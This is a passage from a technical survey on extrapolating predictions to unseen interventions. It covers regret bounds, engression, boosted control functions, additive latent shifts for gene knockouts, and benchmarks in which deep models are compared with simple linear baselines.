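An analyst may be unable to say how f continues but willing to limit how fast it changes. Let f be differentiable with a slope of at most K in absolute value, and let no test covariate lie further than δ from the training support. Two such functions that agree on the support can differ by at most 2δK at a test point, because each can move by at most δK. If every test intervention removes confounding, the regret of any function in the class that agrees with f on the support is therefore at most

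4δ²K².

If only some of the interventions remove confounding, Christiansen and colleagues obtain the same bound plus 4δK√Var(ξ).

Suppose training doses lie between 0 and 4, changing the dose by one unit changes the mean outcome by at most 2, and ξ has variance 1.

| Highest test dose | Bound if all interventions remove confounding | Bound if only some do | Bound for holding the prediction constant above 4 |
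|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 4.5 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 80 | 16 |

The last column again assumes that all interventions remove confounding, and it shows that the choice of continuation affects the largest possible error. Above a dose of 4, the true function can rise or fall by at most δK, so a constant prediction halves this error.

If all interventions preserve confounding, the minimax predictor of one model has a regret of at most 12δ²K² + 32δK√Var(ξ) in any equivalent model. With doses up to 4.1, this bound is 6.9. It is loose here, because a function that agrees with f on the support has a risk of at most (2δK + √Var(ξ))² = 1.96, so its regret is also at most 1.96. Christiansen and colleagues leave open whether their bounds are sharp.

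Training data can refute a proposed K if f is steeper than K somewhere between 0 and 4, but they cannot confirm that f stays within this limit above 4.

### Noise inside the outcome function

Engression, a method by Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen, extracts information about higher doses from the spread of the outcomes. It assumes that noise enters before the nonlinearity:

Y = φ(X + ζ),

where ζ is independent of X and φ is an increasing function. For example, patients may absorb slightly more or less than the recorded dose. Some patients with the highest recorded dose then respond as if they had received an even higher one.

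Suppose that training doses lie between 1 and 4, φ(x) = x², and ζ is uniform between −1 and 1. The analyst knows only that φ is increasing and that ζ has median zero. The median outcome at a dose of x is φ(x), so the training data give φ for doses between 1 and 4. At a dose of 2, the 90th percentile of the outcome is 7.84. This is also the median at a dose of 2.8, so the 90th percentile of ζ must be 0.8. At a dose of 4, the 90th percentile of the outcome is 23.04, so φ(4.8) must be 23.04. Higher percentiles give φ at doses up to 5, one unit beyond the training range.

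Ordinary regression estimates only the mean at each dose and so discards this information. Engression instead fits a model that generates random outcomes. If Ŷ and Ŷ′ are two independent simulated outcomes at the same covariate values, it minimises

E|Y − Ŷ| − ½E|Ŷ − Ŷ′|,

which is smallest when the simulated and true outcomes have the same distribution at each dose.

How much this helps depends on the noise and the loss function. In the example, the analyst knows the median at a dose of 4.5, but the best predictor for squared error is the mean, which depends on φ up to 5.5. For a quarter of patients at that dose, X + ζ exceeds 5, where φ is still unknown. Gaussian noise would in principle reveal φ everywhere, but extremely few patients would have values far from the training range.

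An analyst can use the training data to test part of the model. The curves for different percentiles of Y are horizontal translations of one another if noise enters before the nonlinearity, and vertical translations if it is added afterwards. When φ is linear, the two cases look the same. The test also does not extend beyond the support, where the analyst has to assume that a recorded dose of 4.8 has the same effect as a recorded dose of 4 with 0.8 of extra absorption.

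### Excluding confounding, or requiring independence from Z

The simplest restriction on confounding is to assume there is none. Plain linear regression then recovers β* from a single environment. Data from several environments can contradict this assumption, because without confounding the regression function must be the same in all of them. But finding the same regression function in every training environment does not confirm the assumption. In the two-covariate example, the function is X₁ + X₂ in every training environment under both models, although only Model 2 is free of confounding.

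A weaker restriction concerns the relation between ξ and the exogenous variable Z. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) compares three requirements for the residual Y − h(X): that it be uncorrelated with Z, that it have mean zero for every value of Z, or that it be independent of Z. Saengkyongam and colleagues (2022) used the third for nonlinear models in which Z is too limited to identify f in the usual way.

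An example from Gnecco and colleagues shows what independence adds. Let

X = Z + η,  Y = η + ν,

with η and ν independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The covariate has no effect, so f = 0. Z takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 5/12, 1/6 and 5/12. Consider the predictor h(x) = x − 1 for positive x and x + 1 otherwise. When Z is 1 or −1, h(X) equals η exactly, leaving only the error ν. When Z is 0, the error is ν + 1 or ν − 1 with equal probability. The mean error is therefore zero for every value of Z, and the expected squared error is 0.50, compared with 0.67 for the causal function. An analyst who checks only the means would choose h. The independence requirement excludes it, because its errors are more spread out when Z is 0.

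If Z never took the value 0 in training, the error of h would be ν for every patient, and h would also pass the independence check. Now suppose a test environment has Z = 3 and the analyst's class contains only functions that are constant above 2 and below −2. The expected squared error of h is then 1.67, while the causal function's is still 0.67.

Requiring residuals to be independent of Z also does not help with unseen directions in the linear shift model. The two models that disagree about X₂ both satisfy this requirement, because each model's outcome noise has the same distribution in every environment. Training data can refute the independence assumption if no function in the class has residuals independent of Z. If the spread of outcome noise differs between hospitals, the requirement excludes the true causal function.

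### Sparse causal effects

Niklas Pfister and Jonas Peters proposed in 2022 to use the assumption that only a few covariates affect Y. Suppose there are three covariates, and two training environments shift the covariate means by (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) relative to a reference environment. If the mean of Y rises by 2 each time, the causal coefficients satisfy

β₁ + β₂ = 2 and β₁ + β₃ = 2.

Infinitely many vectors satisfy these equations, including (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2). If at most one covariate has an effect, only (2, 0, 0) remains.

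More generally, suppose that at most s covariates have an effect. Two candidate vectors then differ in at most 2s entries. If no non-zero vector with at most 2s non-zero entries is orthogonal to all the training shifts, only one candidate can fit. With shifts in general position, 2s independent directions are enough. In the simulation by Kostin and colleagues with 15 covariates, the six random mean shifts would identify β* if at most three covariates had an effect.

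The data can refute sparsity if no sufficiently sparse vector fits. But when (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2) both fit, the data give no reason to prefer the first. Sparsity is also not enough to identify the vector when there are too few shifts. If two drugs always change by the same amount and their effects add up to 2, the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) both fit and are equally sparse.

### Non-Gaussian noise

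Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, but other distributions contain further information. Christiansen and colleagues note that in linear non-Gaussian models, the causal function can sometimes be identified without any exogenous variable. Non-Gaussian noise does not help distinguish Models 1 and 2 of the two-covariate example, because they have the same training distribution whatever the shape of the noise.

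The situation changes if the dose also has noise of its own, ω, that is unrelated to severity. Let H be the severity, and let

X₂ = H + ω,  Y = X₁ + H + ν,

where H, ω and ν are independent and non-Gaussian, with variance 1. The drug is useless here. A standard theorem on mixtures of independent non-Gaussian variables implies that the training distribution determines how strongly each source enters Y relative to X₂. One source has a ratio of 1 and another a ratio of 0, while ν enters only Y. The causal effect of the drug is the ratio for the source that reaches Y only through X₂, but the data do not reveal which source that is. Since H = X₂ − ω, the outcome equation can also take the form

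Y = X₁ + X₂ − ω + ν.

In this version, the drug has an effect of 1 and ω is the confounder. Non-Gaussian noise therefore leaves two possible effects, 0 and 1, whereas Gaussian noise would leave infinitely many. With several hidden confounders, the number of possible effects is generally one more than the number of confounders.

A finite set of candidates limits the regret, although it does not identify the minimax predictor. If the test shift in X₂ has a second moment of up to 9, the minimax coefficient on X₂ is 0.09 in one model and 0.91 in the other. A coefficient of 0.5 has a regret of 1.84 in either model, whereas no predictor had bounded regret when every effect was possible. Outside knowledge, such as the direction of the drug's effect, may settle the remaining choice. The training data can show that the noise is non-Gaussian, but if the noise is close to Gaussian, estimating the ratios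 takes a very large sample.

### Boosted control functions: identifying an invariant predictor without f

Gnecco and colleagues pursue a narrower target than the causal function. Their model is

X = GZ + η,  Y = f(X) + ξ,

where Z is independent of (η, ξ), G is a matrix and f may be nonlinear. If Z has too few components to move X in every direction, f may be impossible to identify. They look for the best predictor among those whose error distribution stays the same when the distribution of Z changes.

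Let R be a matrix whose columns span the directions that Z does not move, so that RᵀX = Rᵀη. This part of the covariates may contain information about ξ, and changes in Z do not affect it. The boosted control function adds that information to the causal function:

f⋆(x) = f(x) + E[ξ | RᵀX = Rᵀx].

To compute it, the analyst first regresses X on Z, which gives G, R and the noise η. The analyst then regresses Y on X and η, as a sum of a function of X and a function of η. Finally, the analyst regresses the function of η on RᵀX and adds the result to the function of X.

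The split in the middle step need not be unique. One of their examples has X₁ = Z + η₁, X₂ = Z + η₂ and f(x) = x₁, with E[ξ | η] = η₁. Because X₁ − X₂ = η₁ − η₂, the sums X₁ + η₁ and (2X₁ − X₂) + η₂ are equal, and the data cannot show whether f is x₁ or 2x₁ − x₂. If η₁ and η₂ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, the last step adds (x₁ − x₂)/2 to the first candidate and subtracts it from the second. Either way, the result is 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. If ξ = η₁ + ν, where ν is independent and also has variance 1, and Z has variance 1 in training, the expected squared errors are:

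| Predictor | Formula | Z has variance 1 | Z has variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.67x₁ − 0.33x₂ | 1.33 | 12.3 |
| Boosted control function | 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Causal function | x₁ | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The coefficients 1.5 and −0.5 are also the limit of the minimax formula for linear models as the shift in direction (1, 1) grows without bound. Boosted control functions extend this result to nonlinear f.

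The guarantee covers changes in the distribution of Z, and so shifts of X in the directions Z moved it in training. It does not cover a shift in X₁ alone. If such a shift has variance 9, the error of the boosted control function rises to 3.75 when f(x) = x₁, and it can rise by any amount in other models that fit the training data.

Gnecco and colleagues prove identification when Z is categorical, the function of η is linear, and enough pairs of environments have overlapping covariate distributions. They also prove it when Z is continuous, both functions are differentiable, and the support of (η, Z) has a convex interior. Worst-case optimality also requires strong test shifts, such as Gaussian distributions of Z with arbitrarily large variance when the noise is also Gaussian. If Z varies only as much as in training, ordinary regression is better, as the table shows. When Z moves X outside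 the training support, the functions must again come from a class that extrapolates in a known way.

In a simulation with ten covariates, five exogenous variables and 1,000 training observations, Gnecco and colleagues increased the standard deviation of Z to ten times its training value. The boosted control function's error stayed roughly constant and was lower than the true causal function's. A second simulation confirmed that the directions in which Z moves X are hard to estimate when its weakest effect is small. An error in estimating them would lead the analyst to rely on a combination of covariates that Z actually moves.

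### Identification from a single training distribution

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) assumes neither an exogenous variable nor several environments. It requires ξ to be independent of f(X), but not of all the covariates. X may therefore include effects of Y, and hidden confounding is possible if it preserves this independence.

Under this assumption, the causal function has the same expected squared error among patients with low predicted outcomes as among those with high ones. The method looks for other predictors with this property. It creates synthetic environments by giving the training patients new weights that depend on their predicted outcomes. For a predictor h and a threshold s, it computes

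E[(Y − h(X))²·1{h(X) ≤ s}] − E[(Y − h(X))²]·P(h(X) ≤ s),

where 1{h(X) ≤ s} is 1 for patients with predictions up to s and 0 for the others. The difference is zero at every threshold exactly when the expected squared error is the same at all prediction levels. The method squares the differences, averages them over the distribution of h(X) and adds λ times the result to the ordinary squared error. As λ grows, it approaches the predictor with the smallest error among those whose error is constant in this sense.

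That predictor is the causal function f if E[h(X)ξ] = 0 for every h with constant error. This orthogonality condition removes the confounding term, 2E[ξ(f(X) − h(X))], from the three-term split of the risk in the first section, so f has the smallest risk.

The condition fails when X and Y are jointly Gaussian and the least-squares predictor differs from f. The least-squares residual is then independent of X, so its expected square does not vary with X. The least-squares predictor also has the smallest risk of all predictors, so the method selects it for every λ.

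Yang and colleagues demonstrate the non-Gaussian case with Y = 2X₁ + ξ and X₂ = 0.5Y + noise, where both noise distributions have two well-separated peaks. They trained on 2,000 observations and then changed the equation for X₂, which is an effect of Y.

| Test equation for X₂ | Squared error, least squares | Squared error, λ = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2.86 | 4.01 |
| −0.5Y + noise | 9.17 | 4.03 |
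| Y + tripled noise | 8.93 | 4.02 |
| −Y + noise | 13.86 | 4.01 |

With Gaussian noise of the same variances, unlimited data would give the same least-squares coefficients, and the method would keep them at any λ.

A second experiment used a neural network and a nonlinear causal function with an expected squared error of about 1. The distance from the causal function fell from 0.70 for least squares to 0.41 at λ = 100, then rose to 0.80 at λ = 10,000. Under the strongest change in the effect of Y, the error was 5.01 for least squares and 2.30 for the best λ tested. The theory suggests that λ should grow in proportion to the square root of the sample size, but gives no multiplier for setting it in practice.

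Yang and colleagues provide a test of whether a predictor has constant error, but note that the orthogonality condition cannot be tested with data from a single distribution. In the two-covariate example, X₁ and X₁ + X₂ both have constant error in the training data, and the method selects X₁ + X₂ because it has the smaller risk. This is the causal function in Model 2, where the drug works and the condition holds. In Model 1, where the drug is useless, the condition fails because E[(X₁ + X₂)ξ] = 1, so assuming orthogonality means assuming that Model 1 is false.

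## Restoring identification by assuming how interventions act

Analysts often know which intervention a test environment will involve, such as a higher dose or a new combination of drugs, but not how it will change the data. If the training interventions are labeled and act in a known form, analysts can work out the new intervention's effect from the effects of old ones. For example, if one drug lowers mean blood pressure by 10 points, a second lowers it by 5, and the effects add up, then the two together lower it by 15, even if no training hospital has combined them. Data from hospitals that give one drug at a time can't show whether the effects add up.

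When composition gives the full joint distribution of X and Y in each new environment, not only a mean, the analyst can calculate the minimax predictor for any set of such environments as if they had been in the training data.

### A dose that acts linearly on hidden variables

The impossibility result for unseen values of Z arose because the function from Z to the covariates could be any continuous function. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, assume a linear effect instead. In their model, Z acts on a vector L of latent variables, which the analyst does not observe directly:

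L = MZ + η,  X = ψ(L),  Y = f(L) + ξ.

The matrix M and the functions ψ and f are unknown, and f may be nonlinear. The function ψ loses no information. For example, it might turn the state of an organ into the pixels of a scan. As before, Z is independent of η and ξ, which may be correlated with each other.

The method is easiest to follow if the analyst does observe L. In a made-up example, let

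L = Z + η,  Y = L² + ξ,  ξ = η + ν,

where Z is uniform between −1 and 1 in training, η is standard Gaussian and ν is independent noise with mean zero. The analyst wants the mean outcome when an intervention sets Z to 3, which is E[(3 + η)²] = 10. A regression of Y on Z gives the curve z² + 1 between −1 and 1 and no information beyond. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that two models of this form can have the same mean outcome at every training value of Z and different ones elsewhere. Their method therefore uses L as well. It begins like boosted control functions, with a regression of L on Z, which gives M and η, and then a regression of Y on L and η. Here the second regression gives L² + η. The analyst then adds 3 to each patient's η, applies the estimated f and averages over the patients, which gives 10.

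The last step uses f at values of L around 3. Such values occur in training even though Z never exceeds 1, because a patient with Z = 1 and η = 2 has L = 3. With Gaussian noise, L can take any value in training, so unlimited data determine f everywhere and the mean outcome for every value of Z. If η lay between −1 and 1 instead, L would never exceed 2 in training, and computing the mean outcome even at Z = 1.1 would require f at values of L that do not occur in the data.

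With finite data, this works for a smaller range of shifts. In the Gaussian example, about 0.4% of training patients have L above 3 and about 0.02% have L above 4, compared with 50% and 16% when Z = 3.

The same steps give the best predictor after the intervention, which at Z = 3 is L² + (L − 3). It predicts 9 for a patient with L = 3. The training regression function predicts 11.4 for the same patient, because training patients reach L = 3 only with an unusually high η. Once f is known, the analyst can also simulate the test environment for any value of Z, as in the earlier example of halved doses. This identifies the minimax predictor for any set of interventions on Z.

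When L is hidden, the analyst first has to recover it from X. Saengkyongam and colleagues look for an encoder, a function of X, that is invertible and whose output, when regressed linearly on Z, leaves residuals with mean zero at every value of Z. Suppose X = L + 0.5 sin L in the example. Leaving X unchanged fails the condition on the residuals, because the mean of X given Z is Z + 0.30 sin Z, which is not linear in Z.

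Under some smoothness assumptions, they prove that every encoder that satisfies both conditions equals L up to an affine transformation, such as 2L + 5. This ambiguity is harmless, because a linear effect on L is also a linear effect on 2L + 5, and the regression of Y adjusts f to match. The theorem requires at least as many exogenous variables as latent variables, and training values of Z that fill some open region, so Z can consist of doses but not hospital labels.

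In simulations with one latent variable and 10,000 observations, f was −2L + 10 sin L. A neural network that predicted Y from Z failed outside the training range. The method of Saengkyongam and colleagues improved as the training range of Z widened, and was almost exact outside that range when it covered −1.2 to 1.2. In simulations with up to ten latent variables, they trained on values between −1 and 1 and tested on values between −3 and −1. Their method's errors were far below those of the neural network and close to those of a version given the true latent variables. All the simulated models satisfy the assumptions, so the experiments test the estimation method, not whether real interventions act linearly.

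### Adding up gene knockouts

Biologists can switch off chosen genes in a cell and then measure the activity of thousands of others. With 1,000 candidate genes there are 499,500 pairs, so experiments cover only a small share of the combinations. Von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, study how to predict the rest. Each experiment has a label z with one entry per gene, so with three genes, (1, 1, 0) means that genes 1 and 2 are switched off. The model is

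L = L₀ + Wz,  X = ψ(L),

where L₀ is the latent state of an unperturbed cell and column k of W is the shift that knocking out gene k causes. There is no separate outcome Y. The aim is to predict the whole distribution of the measurements X under a new label.

Interventions whose effects add on the latent scale can still interact on the measured scale. Suppose X = exp(L) is the activity of a single gene, with L₀ standard Gaussian. One knockout doubles the median activity and another triples it. The shifts in L are log 2 and log 3, so the double knockout multiplies the median by 6. Adding the changes in X would give a factor of 4. The analyst can learn the right scale from the data, because log X is Gaussian and X is not.

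Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the training data identify the latent variables and the training shifts up to an orthogonal transformation, which is a rotation or reflection of the latent space. To see why, let the latent variables be standard Gaussian in a reference environment with label z₀, and let environment e shift their mean by c_e = W(z_e − z₀). The log density ratio between the two environments is

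c_eᵀl − |c_e|²/2,

which is linear in the latent state l. The analyst can compute this ratio from the densities of X, because ψ distorts both densities in the same way and the distortion cancels. Each training perturbation thus reveals one linear function of the latent variables. If the shifts span the latent space, these functions determine L up to an affine transformation, and only orthogonal transformations keep a standard Gaussian standard. The theorem assumes that ψ is smooth and invertible, that L₀ is Gaussian, and that the analyst knows the number of latent variables.

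Under the same assumptions, the distribution for a new label z is identified if

z − z₀ lies in the span of the training differences z_e − z₀.

Suppose that the training data contain unperturbed cells, cells without gene 1 and cells without gene 2. The labels of the two knockouts differ from the unperturbed label by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). These differences sum to (1, 1, 0), so the analyst can predict the double knockout. The label of gene 3, (0, 0, 1), is not a combination of the two differences, so the analyst cannot predict a knockout of gene 3 or any multiple knockout that includes it. If the data instead contain unperturbed cells, the knockout of gene 1 and the double knockout of genes 1 and 2, the analyst can find the effect of knocking out gene 2 alone by subtraction.

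This resembles the span condition for linear models, but it applies to the labels and not to the shifts. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show the difference with an example that has two latent variables and knockout shifts of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) for genes 1, 2 and 3. The training knockouts, of genes 1 and 2, shift the latent variables in both directions, so the latent space is fully identified. The shift for gene 3 lies in the span of the training shifts, and it equals the effect of knocking out genes 1 and 2 together, which the analyst can predict. But nothing in the data connects the label "gene 3" with the shift (1, 1), so a model in which its shift is (−5, 2) fits equally well.

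An analyst can supply the missing connection with embeddings, lists of numbers that describe each gene and come from the literature or from a model trained on other data. If the shift is a linear function of the embedding, the span condition applies to the embeddings instead of the labels. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give genes 1, 2 and 3 the embeddings (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1, 1) and (1.2, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2). The third equals the first plus 0.2 times the second, so the predicted shift for gene 3 is (1, 0.2). If the true shift is (1, 1), as in the previous example, the prediction is wrong, and the training data cannot be used to detect the error. Embeddings identify the effect of a new gene only if genes with related embeddings have related effects.

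### Multiplying density ratios

The Gaussian model has a consequence that does not mention latent variables. If p(x; z) is the density of the measurements under label z, then

p(x; 1,1,0) ∝ p(x; 1,0,0) · p(x; 0,1,0) / p(x; 0,0,0).

In the example with X = exp(L), this formula combines the densities with medians of 2, 3 and 1 into one with a median of 6. The analyst could apply the formula even if the two knockouts left some latent directions unexplored. So this extrapolation does not require identifying the latent variables, and the gene 3 example shows that identifying them is not sufficient.

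*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds a more general theory on density ratios. Instead of additive shifts, it assumes that the log density ratio of the latent variables, relative to a reference label, is linear in a known description φ(z) of the label, apart from a constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Extrapolation to a new label then works if that label's description is a weighted sum of training descriptions, with weights that add up to 1. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues is the special case in which the latent variables are Gaussian and φ(z) is the label itself.

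The description may include interactions. Suppose that each pair of genes can have a joint effect on the log density beyond the two single effects, but that triples add nothing further. For three genes, the density for the triple knockout is then

p(111) ∝ p(110) · p(101) · p(011) · p(000) / [p(100) · p(010) · p(001)].

With ten genes, the assumption about pairs lets the unperturbed cells, the ten single knockouts and the 45 pairs determine all 1,024 combinations. It replaces 968 experiments, but testing it would take data on at least some triples. Yi and colleagues also cover interventions that each replace a different mechanism in a causal model, since their log density ratios add up too. The theory requires all the distributions to have the same support, so it excludes an intervention that fixes a latent variable at exactly zero.

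*Intervention Generalization* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues, 2023) earlier used products and ratios of densities without any latent variables. It replaces additivity with a factorization in which the density of X is proportional to a product of unknown positive factors, and the analyst knows which interventions enter each factor. Such a model can represent hidden variables and feedback loops without describing them.

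Take three treatments that are each either on or off, and suppose that

p(x; z) ∝ f₁(x; z₁, z₂) · f₂(x; z₂, z₃).

Treatments 1 and 3 never enter the same factor. If the training data contain every setting of treatments 1 and 2 with treatment 3 off, and every setting of treatments 2 and 3 with treatment 1 off, they cover six of the eight combinations. The other two follow. For all three treatments together,

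p(x; 1,1,1) ∝ p(x; 1,1,0) · p(x; 0,1,1) / p(x; 0,1,0).

If X records only whether a cell is active, the formula multiplies odds. Suppose the odds of activity are 1 to 1 under treatment 2 alone, 3 to 1 under treatments 1 and 2, and 2 to 1 under treatments 2 and 3. The predicted odds under all three are 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

The factors may be arbitrary functions, so two treatments in the same factor can interact in any way, but the training data must contain their combinations. If every treatment enters one common factor, the factorization imposes no restriction and the training data identify no new combination. Some factorizations imply conditional independences that an analyst can test in the training data, but Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues note that the analyst must then assume that they also hold under untested combinations.

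They tested the approach on two biological networks, training on the baseline and single interventions and testing on combinations. One was a cell-signalling system with four interventions, and the other was a simulated part of the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli* with ten. Neither source contained joint interventions, so the test outcomes came from simulators fitted to the single-intervention data. A method based on a causal graph without loops did best when the simulator had that structure, and the factor methods did best when the simulator was a factor model. On the *E. coli* network, a standard machine learning method that used only the labels did surprisingly well and was almost indistinguishable from linear regression. The effects in the cell-signalling data were less additive, and combinations there were difficult to predict without structural assumptions.

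### Inferring interactions from the spread of the outcomes

If the experiments vary only one factor at a time, products of densities cannot reveal an interaction between two factors, because an interaction term requires data on the pair. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, obtain the information from the noise, as in engression. They replace additivity by the model

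Y = Σ_j f_j(X_j) + Σ_k g_k(β_kᵀX + h_k(ε)),

where the interaction functions g_k are nonlinear, ε is Gaussian, and the second sum increases with ε.

Consider two drugs and two possible models:

Model A: Y = exp(X₁ + X₂ + ε)
Model B: Y = exp(X₁) + exp(X₂) − 1 + ε

When a patient takes only one drug, the median outcome is the same in both models, but at a dose of 1 of each drug, it is 7.39 in Model A and 4.44 in Model B. Single-drug data can still distinguish the models, because raising one dose from 0 to 1 multiplies the spread by 2.72 in Model A and leaves it unchanged in Model B. The inference relies on noise entering only inside the interaction functions. If high doses made outcomes more variable for some other reason, such as measurement error, the method could infer an interaction that does not exist.

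Šola and colleagues prove that single-factor data identify the response to every combination of doses within the training ranges. They assume, among other things, that the noise is unbounded, that the interaction functions are built from exponentials, and that different interaction terms involve different sets of covariates. The neural network they use in practice does not enforce all the conditions.

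The method, called DExtrI, was trained on single-drug data from two large cancer drug screens and tested on drug combinations. The table gives the mean squared error divided by the variance of the training outcomes.

| Method | O'Neil screen, 38 drugs | ALMANAC screen, 101 drugs |
|---|---|---|
| DExtrI | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Engression | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| Additive neural network | 1.68 | 0.73 |
| Ordinary neural network | 2.52 | 0.81 |
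| Linear regression | 1.76 | 0.87 |

On the O'Neil screen, modelling interactions greatly reduced the error, but it was still as large as the variance of the training outcomes. On ALMANAC, the additive network was better. Šola and colleagues also varied five neural network training settings one at a time, then predicted how well networks would perform under new combinations of those settings. DExtrI had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks, though its lead on one of the seven was negligible. Since the best method changes from one dataset to the next, an analyst with only single-factor data has no reliable way to choose between an additive model and one with interactions.

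### New combinations of genes already perturbed

Gene-perturbation experiments offer a more direct test of additivity, because biologists have measured the effects of perturbing many genes both singly and in pairs. To fit their additive shift model, von Kügelgen and colleagues use an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that map measurements to latent variables and back. Measuring a cell destroys it, so nobody can observe the same cell with and without a knockout. For each pair of experiments, the training procedure therefore encodes cells from one, adds the estimated difference in shifts, decodes the result and compares its distribution with that of cells from the other.

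They first ran a simulation in which the training data included all three knockout shifts given above. The method accurately predicted the double knockout of genes 1 and 2. Its latent shift, (1, 1), equals that of gene 3, so the decoder had been trained on such cells. The double knockout of genes 1 and 3 has a shift of (2, 1), which is four standard deviations from the nearest training mean. The method found the right latent distribution, but the decoded distribution did not fully match the true one. In theory, Gaussian latent variables cover the whole space, but a finite sample contains almost no cells that far out.

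Von Kügelgen and colleagues then tested the autoencoder on two real datasets, with 131 and 158 gene pairs. The training data contained all single perturbations and a quarter of the pairs, so every test pair satisfied the span condition. The autoencoder outperformed earlier deep learning methods, but did no better than a linear regression of mean gene activity on the labels. The regression also assumes additive shifts, but on the measured scale, so learning a latent scale brought no measurable benefit on these data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest noise may be the reason, because in their simulations the nonlinear method's advantage disappeared as noise increased.

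Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models on one of the same datasets. Five were foundation models, pretrained on millions of other cells. They trained the models on 100 single-gene perturbations and 62 pairs and tested them on 62 other pairs, using five random splits. Every deep learning model had a substantially higher error than the additive baseline, which summed the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale and used no data on pairs.

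Additivity is only an approximation. Across all 124 pairs and 1,000 measured genes, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 significant deviations from the additive prediction, about 4% of the 124,000 possible ones. The joint effect was most often smaller than the sum of the two single effects. The additive baseline cannot predict any of these deviations, and none of the deep learning models detected interactions better than a baseline that predicts no change from unperturbed cells.

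These results support additivity for an average pair of genes. They are not enough for a worst-case analysis, because the largest errors will occur in the pairs that interact most strongly, and those errors can be large even when the average error is low.

### Genes never perturbed in training

Additivity gives no prediction for a gene that the training experiments never perturbed, as the example with gene 3 showed. Some models use outside knowledge to predict the effects of perturbing such genes. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) introduced a neural network, GEARS, that uses a database of gene functions to relate new genes to those already perturbed. In the paper's tests on held-out genes, GEARS did better than a baseline that predicts no change, an earlier neural network, and a method that propagates effects along an estimated gene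 network.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues added two other baselines. One predicts the average outcome over all training perturbations, regardless of the new gene, and the other is a linear model with gene embeddings computed from the training data. On three datasets, neither GEARS nor the foundation models consistently outperformed either baseline. In independent studies, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep learning models, and *Systema* (2025) found that simple averages did about as well as three established methods across data from ten experiments.

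The comparison also shows which outside information helps. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues put the foundation models' gene embeddings into their linear model, it beat the average but did not consistently beat the same model with embeddings from the training data. Only a linear model with embeddings from separate perturbation experiments consistently beat all other approaches. For two of the three datasets, those experiments used a different cell line, and the predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in both lines. This agrees with the theory of embeddings, because data on a perturbation's effects in other experiments connect a gene's label to its shift more directly than data on unperturbed cells do. But using such data also makes the task easier, since biologists must already have perturbed the gene in another experiment.

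*Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment that trained models on three cell lines and tested them on a fourth. The average effect of each perturbation in the training lines correlated better with the observed changes than any learned model's predictions did. The best learned model, a linear one using gene embeddings from a language model, had a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.46 for the best deep learning model.

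Researchers still disagree about how to score such predictions. According to *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026), Mejia and colleagues showed that some common measures give good scores to a model that predicts the same average response to every perturbation. This average baseline does much worse when the error gives more weight to the genes that a perturbation changes most. For this reason, a review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026), considers it still open whether foundation models beat simple baselines. The dispute matters most for unseen genes, where the average is a main baseline. For new pairs of known genes, von Kügelgen and colleagues used such weighted measures, and linear regression still matched the best deep learning method.

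If no embedding is trustworthy, the analyst has to treat the shift from a new gene as unknown, as Kostin and colleagues do for unseen shifts in their gene-expression experiment.

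## What data from the test environment can and cannot settle

Once a test environment exists, an analyst can collect labelled data from it, which contain both the covariates X and the outcome Y, or unlabelled data, which contain only X. The first data from a new hospital tend to be unlabelled because hospitals usually record a patient's covariates before the outcome.

In the two-covariate example, every model with causal coefficients (1, c) fits the training data. Since X₂ = A₂ + η₂, its outcome equation is

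Y = X₁ + η₂ + ν + cA₂,

and A₂ is zero in training. Suppose that a test hospital gives every patient 3 units more of the drug than the training hospitals would have, so that A₂ = 3. Its unlabelled data show that the mean of X₂ has risen by 3 and that its variance is still 1. But c plays no part in generating the covariates, so they have the same distribution in every model. Even a million unlabelled patients leave c completely undetermined.

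The unlabelled data do narrow the problem. The best predictor in this hospital is X₁ + (X₂ − 3) + 3c, and the analyst now knows all of it except the constant 3c. The average outcome supplies the constant, because

E[Y] = E[X₁] + 3c.

The averages of X₁, X₂ and Y over 50 patients are enough to estimate c with a standard error of about 0.05, even if outcomes are not linked to individual patients.

This works only if the mean of X₂ has shifted. If the hospital instead varies doses at random around the old level, with variance 9, the average outcome equals E[X₁] for every c. The analyst then needs data that pair each outcome with its dose. If the shifts in the two covariates are unrelated, the covariance between X₂ and Y is 1 + 9c, which determines c.

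Unlabelled test data are enough when the training data already determine β* and the noise covariances. In the one-covariate example of the first section, an analyst who assumed too small a bound on the shift had an expected squared error of 1.96. The analyst could have learned the true size of the shift from the test covariates and reduced the error to 0.94 by switching to the right slope.

### Matching the training and test covariates

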